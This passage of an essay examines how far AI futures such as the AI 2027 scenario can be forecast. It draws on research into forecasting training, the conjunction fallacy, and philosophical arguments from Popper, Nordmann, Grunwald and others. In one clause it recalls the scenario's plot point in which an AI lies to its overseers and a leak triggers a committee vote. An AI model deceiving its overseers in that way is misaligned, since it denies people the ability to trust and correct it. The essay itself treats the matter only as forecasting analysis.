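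| How people worked, year 1 | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| In teams | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Averaged over the three rows, scenario training reduced the error by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. Both improvements over no training were statistically significant. But among teams in the last week of a question, people with scenario training did slightly worse than people with no training. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training.

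The result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier exercises, because the training warned against the mistakes his experts had made. It told forecasters not to overpredict change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, it also covered exploring assumptions, identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of imagining more futures from the benefit of making the probabilities add up. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a later course of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, but it also leaves open which parts of the course helped.

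Training of this kind differs from reading one vivid story mainly because a forecaster has to put numbers on the branches the story leaves out. The story shows only one branch and gives no probability for it. Suppose an analyst in 1982 gives an invasion of Poland a 2% chance. She thinks the superpowers would be 20% likely to suspend relations after an invasion and 0.2% likely to do so without one. The branch with an invasion contributes 0.4% and the branch without one about 0.2%, so she gives a suspension about a 0.6% chance overall. She can hardly commit the conjunction fallacy of rating an invasion followed by a suspension as more likely than a suspension, because she gets the total by adding the second branch to the 0.4%.

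The tournament's forecasters also answered precise questions that closed after about three months on average, and they could see their scores. Nobody can practise forecasting superintelligence this way. The training is good evidence that ordinary people can learn to handle alternatives better, but weaker evidence that anyone who considers several AI scenarios will forecast well.

### Wording and bets

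Some psychologists doubt that conjunction errors reveal much about people's reasoning, partly because small changes in wording can remove most of the errors, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves found. Gigerenzer (1991) refers to the findings as "so-called biases".

Students in one study estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share making this error fell to 31%. When the question instead described 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%.

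A better question can prevent much of the conjunction fallacy, so it is not a fixed feature of how people think. Counting individual men probably helps because people can picture those over 55 with heart attacks as part of the larger group of men with heart attacks. A forecaster could try the same method on AI by imagining 100 ways the next decade might go and deciding how many include superintelligence, and how many of those also include a stolen model. But she would still have to judge the numbers herself, because there is no real group of futures to survey.

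Misunderstanding can't explain all the errors either. In one experiment, students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Among those playing for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one wins too. The students didn't have to interpret the word "probability", and the prize gave them a reason to choose well.

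Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in daily life. They argue that the tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever is representative or easy to bring to mind is probably more common than outright contradictions.

### When a story is evidence

A more serious objection is that a detailed story can give its readers real information. The analyst who drew the tree put the probability of a suspension without an invasion at 0.2%. A colleague who had never thought about Poland might give 0.2% as the total probability of a suspension, while someone prompted to think about Poland would give 0.4% for both an invasion and a suspension. Their answers would look much like the results from Istanbul, although both had reasoned sensibly from the possibilities they had in mind. The colleague would have failed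 to allow for causes he hadn't thought of, which is a more forgivable mistake than an error in logic.

This may explain part of the result for Poland, and it fits the smaller effect for oil, where the cause was obvious. It can't explain the heart-attack problem, because the students saw both statements together and few of them would have needed reminding that older men have more heart attacks.

Readers have good reason to raise their estimate of an outcome's probability if a story makes them aware of a mechanism they had overlooked. Someone who learns from AI 2027 that AI could speed up AI research should think superintelligence by 2030 more likely. The scenario's further detail that Chinese spies steal a model in February 2027 should not raise that estimate, unless the reader had overlooked theft and has reason to think it would speed up AI development.

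Readers also have to ask what evidence supports the mechanism apart from the story. In April 2025 there was little direct evidence of how much AI could speed up AI research. By November 2026 METR had produced an estimate for Anthropic, which is a much better reason to change a forecast than how easy the process is to imagine.

Writers can have good reasons for adding detail to a forecast even though it makes the forecast less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% with one that it will be between 3% and 12%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more useful. Detail becomes a problem when readers take it as a sign that the writer knows more. Readers who have learned about the multiple stage fallacy or the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a forecast by naming the fallacy,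 without looking at the forecast's numbers.

None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, so applying their results to readers of AI 2027 takes some guesswork. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning people to read the scenario, a plain list of its forecasts and the evidence for them, or an equally detailed story in which progress slows, then asking everyone for probabilities of the same outcomes. If readers of the scenario gave higher probabilities than readers of the list, the narrative would be responsible, because both groups would have had the same evidence. If readers of the slow story gave probabilities lower than the list group's by the same amount, that would suggest people respond to whichever story they read.

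Tetlock now favours combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, a proposal he and Scoblic defend in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). A forecaster can use several scenarios to find events she had overlooked, then estimate the probability of each event separately, including all the routes to it. Many scenario planners resist this combination because they think there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to, but the forecaster doesn't need a probability for every future.

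## Whether the future of a technology can be known

Estimating the probability of each event in a scenario makes sense only if present evidence bears on those events. Some philosophers think present evidence often doesn't bear on the future of a new technology, because its future depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. If they are right, there is a limit to how much better training and clearer questions can help forecasters.

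### Popper's argument

Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. He outlined the proof in a 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared in Spanish as *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972). By historicism he meant the view that the social sciences should mainly aim to predict history, and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. He had fascists and communists in mind, and dedicated the book to the victims of their belief in historical destiny. The book itself, he admitted, showed only that historicism was an unfruitful method. In the preface he tried to refute it in five steps:

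1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

Almost everyone can accept the first step, including people who think ideas are by-products of material conditions. Popper's informal reason for the second, decisive step is that if knowledge really grows, people can't know today what they will only learn tomorrow. He didn't consider this a proof, and referred readers to a more complicated proof that tries to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

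Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, and its owner wants it to predict the answer on Monday. If it has to do the whole calculation first, it won't have the answer until Friday, which is too late for a prediction. If it finds a shortcut and gets the answer on Monday, it has made the discovery on Monday rather than predicted a later discovery. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies of predictors and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

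He limited the conclusion himself. It rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge could influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain events will follow under certain conditions.

Alasdair MacIntyre used the wheel to make a similar argument in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel has to explain what a wheel is. Once she has described the hub and the spokes, she has invented it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as the first of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre found in human affairs. The other three are that people can't predict their own decisions, that they try to outguess one another as players do in a game, and that small accidents can have large effects. These three all matter in AI 2027. The committee's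 vote is a decision its members have yet to make, the United States and China have reasons to mislead each other, and the vote might not happen if nobody leaked the evidence that the AI lied.

MacIntyre accepted that people can predict some things, since nobody could plan a life otherwise. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he had argued that the social sciences would never produce scientific explanations, because their subject matter lacks the kind of predictability such explanations need. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this view would make social science impossible. An unwelcome consequence doesn't refute a view, but at least some social facts are predictable, since demographers can predict next year's population of most countries quite closely.

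### Predicting a discovery without making it

The wheel example works because the prediction includes the design. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads without knowing how. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, without needing to know how the machine that did it in 1997 would work. Experts in a 2025 survey gave probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, though none of them could have written the proof. The Automated Coder is a similar milestone, because its definition specifies what the AI can do for a company but not how it works.

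Popper's argument therefore rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that someone will make a discovery with a certain effect. There is also a gap between his second step and his third, because a total can be predictable even when the individual events are not. A life insurer can't tell which of its customers will die this year, but it can estimate how many will. Suppose 1,000 research projects each have an independent 10% chance of success. Nobody knows which will succeed or what they will find. But the standard deviation of the number of successes is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so there is about a 95% chance that between 81 and 119 projects will succeed. If progress in AI comes from many small improvements, this may be why graphs of AI performance are often smoother than the history of any single idea.

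The calculation works only if the 10% is right and the projects are independent. If all 1,000 projects need the same missing idea, they will all fail until someone has it, and counting the projects does little to predict when that will be. People who expect AI to keep improving steadily tend to think the remaining progress will come from many small steps. Kapoor and Narayanan think something more basic is missing, since they don't believe any laboratory can build strong AGI just by scaling up its models.

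### Laws and trends

A steady rate of progress is a trend, and Popper's argument about trends is a bigger problem for AI forecasters than his proof. A law of nature holds everywhere under its stated conditions, whereas a trend is only a fact about what has happened in some place over some period. In passages that appear in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper argues that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Marx, for example, saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, but Popper would hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists overlooked such conditions because they could not "imagine a change in the conditions of change".

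Scientists make accurate long-range predictions of some events, such as eclipses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that laws supply conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An astronomer who observes X can then predict Y unconditionally. Over long periods this works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is all three, because empty space separates it from everything else and its motions repeat. Wack's flood on the Ganges is at least recurrent, since the monsoon comes every year. Modern society is none of these, and a takeoff has never happened.

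Richard Hudelson replied that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development are impossible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He may be right, but forecasters don't need such laws. Popper didn't deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful. He wanted people who rely on a trend to look for the conditions under which it would end. Kurzweil comes closest to the mistake Popper described, with a "law" of accelerating returns which he says continues through wars and recessions. Few AI forecasters are historicists in the full sense, and Popper admitted that he had given historicism arguments that, to his knowledge, no historicist had made.

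### One extrapolated stage and one invented stage

AI 2027 contains stages of both kinds. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast automated coding by extending METR's trend in time horizons to a level they thought sufficient. This is a prediction of measured performance, which Popper's proof doesn't rule out. The trend will continue only if researchers find many improvements, but the forecast doesn't depend on which ones.

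The forecast is still open to Popper's objection about trends. Time horizons have grown partly because companies kept adding computing power and researchers, and neither can grow at the same rate forever. The team's replacement model allows for slower growth in both, which is roughly what he asked for.

The invented stage is in the slowdown ending, where the company switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee, an outcome that depends on what the researchers in the story discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues could not have known in April 2025 that the design would produce an obedient superintelligence unless they knew how to build one, and then they would have solved the problem they left to their characters. They could describe the general idea because it already existed, but they had to stipulate that it works.

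A forecaster could still ask how likely it is that someone will find a working design by 2028, just as the Stone Age forecaster could ask about moving loads. But today's forecaster would have much less evidence than Lifland and Jurkovic, who had several years of measurements for automated coding. No one has controlled a superintelligence before, and she can't tell whether researchers need many small improvements or one missing idea.

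The takeoff forecast has the same weakness. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence without help from AI. They were estimating how much work it takes to acquire knowledge that nobody has. The figure could be right, but no comparable period of research exists to check it against.

### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement for treating possibilities as facts. They would start a sentence with something that might become possible and end it with a consequence that seemed to need immediate attention. His most extreme example starts with a fair hypothetical question about whether withholding a treatment for ageing would amount to murder if people could conquer ageing. The question then becomes a claim that anyone who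 now doubts that research can deliver such a treatment is complicit in murder, however remote the treatment is.

A rising curve makes it easier to drop the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. That phrase can be read in two ways, and neither gives that date. If the speed kept growing 20-fold every four years, it would reach natural speech, at roughly 150 words or 6,000 bits a minute, by 2013. If it kept growing by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would be only about 170 bits, or 22 letters, a minute in 2020.

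Nordmann also denied that any trend led from this kind of control to communication that resembles speech. He was too pessimistic. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman with paralysis had communicated at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. That is less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, and the system decoded her attempts to speak, not her thoughts. But it came much closer to the workshop's hopes than Nordmann's argument suggested.

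Nordmann made a similar mistake about AI. Bostrom had argued that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of taking a possibility seriously only because nobody could rule it out, and compared this to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. He is right that a lack of disproof is not evidence. But Bostrom only asked people to consider human-level AI, and the head of Google DeepMind now gives it an even chance by 2030. People who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have started preparing for it much too late.

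With the chain rule, people can consider a speculative scenario without treating its first step as certain. If an official thinks AI is 20% likely to automate AI research by 2028, and superintelligence is 60% likely to follow within a year if it does, she should plan for a 12% chance of that sequence, not 60%. A 12% chance of something so serious could still justify a lot of preparation. Nordmann worried that imagined futures draw scarce ethical attention away from technologies people already have. That is a good reason to compare the two uses of attention, but not to ignore everything uncertain.

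### Plausibility inside an imagined world

A scenario's later stages raise a further difficulty because, as Nordmann explains in *(Im)Plausibility2*, people judge plausibility against the background of a particular world, normally their own. Nordmann calls something plausible if it is feasible and people wouldn't be terribly surprised to see it happen. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible but not feasible, because people couldn't make one. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities used to run them, but they aren't plausible as public transport today.

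The later stages of a scenario take place in a different world, so readers must judge both how plausible that world is and how plausible the events would be within it. In a world where people can read minds, it is plausible that the police would arrest criminals before they acted, but the world itself may be much less plausible. Nordmann calls the combined judgement plausibility squared. He thinks it becomes intractable, because there is no accepted way to combine its two parts. Conversely, he considers a world in climate catastrophe quite plausible, but finds it extremely implausible that people in that world would hang huge mirrors in space to cool it.

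In AI 2027's slowdown ending, China's superintelligence agrees to cooperate with the stronger American one in return for resources in deep space. The bargain makes sense if two such systems exist, since space has plenty for both and the weaker one could lose everything in a fight. A reader who accepts this has not yet judged whether the two systems will ever exist. If she had a probability for their existence and another for the bargain given that they exist, she would multiply them. Plausibility has no numbers, so she can easily mistake her confidence in the bargain for confidence in the whole story, and the same thing can happen at every later stage.

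Nordmann suggests two ways to restate such a claim. A writer can drop the reference to the future, present the world as purely imaginary, and ask whether people would want it. Or the writer can present the claim as a direct extension of current research, though Nordmann doubts that this would work for many claims. It now works easily for the claim that AI speeds up AI research, because METR has estimated the effect at Anthropic, but it doesn't work for the bargain over deep space.

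Nordmann's further claim that no foresight method can settle judgements of plausibility squared is too strong. When Shell's planners considered how Saudi Arabia and Iran would act in a world of scarce oil, they relied on facts about those countries' reserves and spending that would still hold in that world. Such judgements become harder as less of what people know still applies, and very little of what anyone knows about diplomacy may apply to a negotiation between superintelligences.

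Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann considers only one use of the future, which is to prepare on the basis of knowledge about what may come. Urueña distinguishes predictive, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic approaches. In the critical-hermeneutic approach, people examine together why they find a future plausible or desirable, as a way of resisting the errors Nordmann describes. Urueña's reply is a good defence of the British government's scenarios, which have no probabilities attached, but it doesn't help Kokotajlo and colleagues, who were aiming for predictive accuracy.

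### Grunwald and Sand on justification and truth

Armin Grunwald works on technology assessment, a field that advises decision-makers on the effects of new technologies. He argues in *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment* that statements about future circumstances can be justified but are not "capable of truth", since nobody can conclusively check them when the decision has to be made. He makes an exception for consequences that follow from a machine's design, because a laboratory can test those. In AI 2027, for example, the number of copies of Agent-3 that OpenBrain can run follows from the company's computing power and the amount each copy needs, but whether a government would deploy the copies throughout its military depends on circumstances that no laboratory can reproduce.

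Grunwald argues that a forecaster can't solve this problem by stating how reliable her forecast is, because that statement is itself a forecast and would need its own forecast of reliability, and so on without end. Since nobody can guarantee accuracy, he asks forecasters for good reasons instead. If an analyst gives reasons, other people can examine them and perhaps agree on a basis for acting. A fortune-teller may make surprisingly good predictions, but people can only believe her or not. The critic titotal could find the curve that reaches infinity only because Lifland and Jurkovic had published how their model worked, not just the date it produced.

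In later work, Grunwald treats statements about technological futures mainly as evidence about the present. Writers can build a scenario only from what they now know, assume, hope and fear, so readers can learn about those things whether or not the events happen. Kapoor and Narayanan's stages, for example, show how much weight they give to institutions, and those in AI 2027 show how much its writers worry about secret progress inside one company. This is a useful way to read a scenario, but an official can't use it to judge whether to expect superintelligence.

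Grunwald's regress would also discredit weather forecasts. A weather forecaster's estimate of her own reliability is itself a forecast, but she can base it on thousands of earlier forecasts that have been checked. Forecasts of takeoff are harder to trust mainly because they have no such record.

In *How the future has a grip on US*, Martin Sand makes the broader reply that nobody can observe the past either, yet people claim to know a great deal about it. They infer it from present observations, and they can make inferences about the future the same way. Anyone who rejects knowledge of the future because it can't be compared with reality would have to reject most of history too. Sand adds that sceptics rely on such inferences themselves when they claim that the future is open. He calls his position a modest realism about the future.

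Sand is right that being in the future doesn't by itself make an event unknowable. Astronomers know more about the solar eclipse that will cross Britain in September 2090 than historians know about what Shakespeare was doing in September 1590. But past events leave traces, and a historian who doubts one document can look for another. A superintelligence that might exist in 2030 has left no traces, so forecasters have to reason from its causes. That works well only if each cause is very likely to produce the next, as it is on the Ganges. Modest realism therefore supports forecasts of automated coding much better than it supports forecasts of what a superintelligence will do.

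In *The shining*, Virmajoki thinks grand debates about the nature of time or whether the future exists distract people who study futures, and would rather examine how researchers generate and justify particular claims. Grunwald and Sand disagree about whether statements about the future can count as knowledge, but both would want a reader of AI 2027 to ask what reasons support each stage.

### Possibilities without probabilities

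Sometimes the reasons aren't good enough to support any probability. The philosopher Gregor Betz, writing largely about climate forecasts, proposes that scientists should then state only what is possible. Scenario sets without probabilities do this informally, but Betz wants stricter rules. Scientists who report only what they have shown to be possible will leave out dangers that nobody has analysed yet, while a list of everything they can't rule out would be endless. He therefore distinguishes three groups: possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know, possibilities that someone has described but nobody has confirmed or ruled out, and those that scientists have ruled out.

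AI that contributes to AI research now belongs among Betz's confirmed possibilities, since it exists. A thousandfold intelligence explosion within a year belongs among the unconfirmed ones, because the dispute over returns to research is unresolved. Readers can't see this difference when five scenarios are all called "plausible". But Betz's groups are also coarse, because one unconfirmed possibility may be a hundred times more likely than another.

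Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people who have to act need probabilities anyway. Suppose an official can afford only one of two programmes. The first saves $10 billion if AI automates AI research by 2028, and nothing otherwise. The second saves $2 billion if AI does not do so, and nothing if it does. If p is the probability of automation by 2028, the first programme saves more on average when

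10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/6.

If the official wants the largest average saving and chooses the first programme, she is acting as though the probability is above one in six, even if she insists that nobody can justify a number.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave another reason to use probabilities and keep them consistent. People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%, would on average have paid $158 for a set of tickets, one for each future, when exactly one ticket would pay $100.

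This argument shows that probabilities should be consistent with one another, but not that they should have any particular value. Two people could give superintelligence by 2030 probabilities of 1% and 90%, and both could be consistent. Betz worries that an adviser will pass on such a number as if science supported it. Some rules for making decisions, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, need no probabilities. But an official who follows that rule makes a choice that depends on the most extreme disaster on her list, so she still needs rough probabilities to decide what to include.

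A range of probabilities is often the best compromise. If the adviser can justify only a range of 5% to 50% for automated research by 2028, that range includes the threshold of one in six (about 17%), so the evidence isn't enough to decide which programme to choose. The official then has to use her own judgement and take responsibility for it. If the adviser can justify 20% to 60%, the first programme is better on average at every probability in the range, and neither he nor the official needs a more exact figure.
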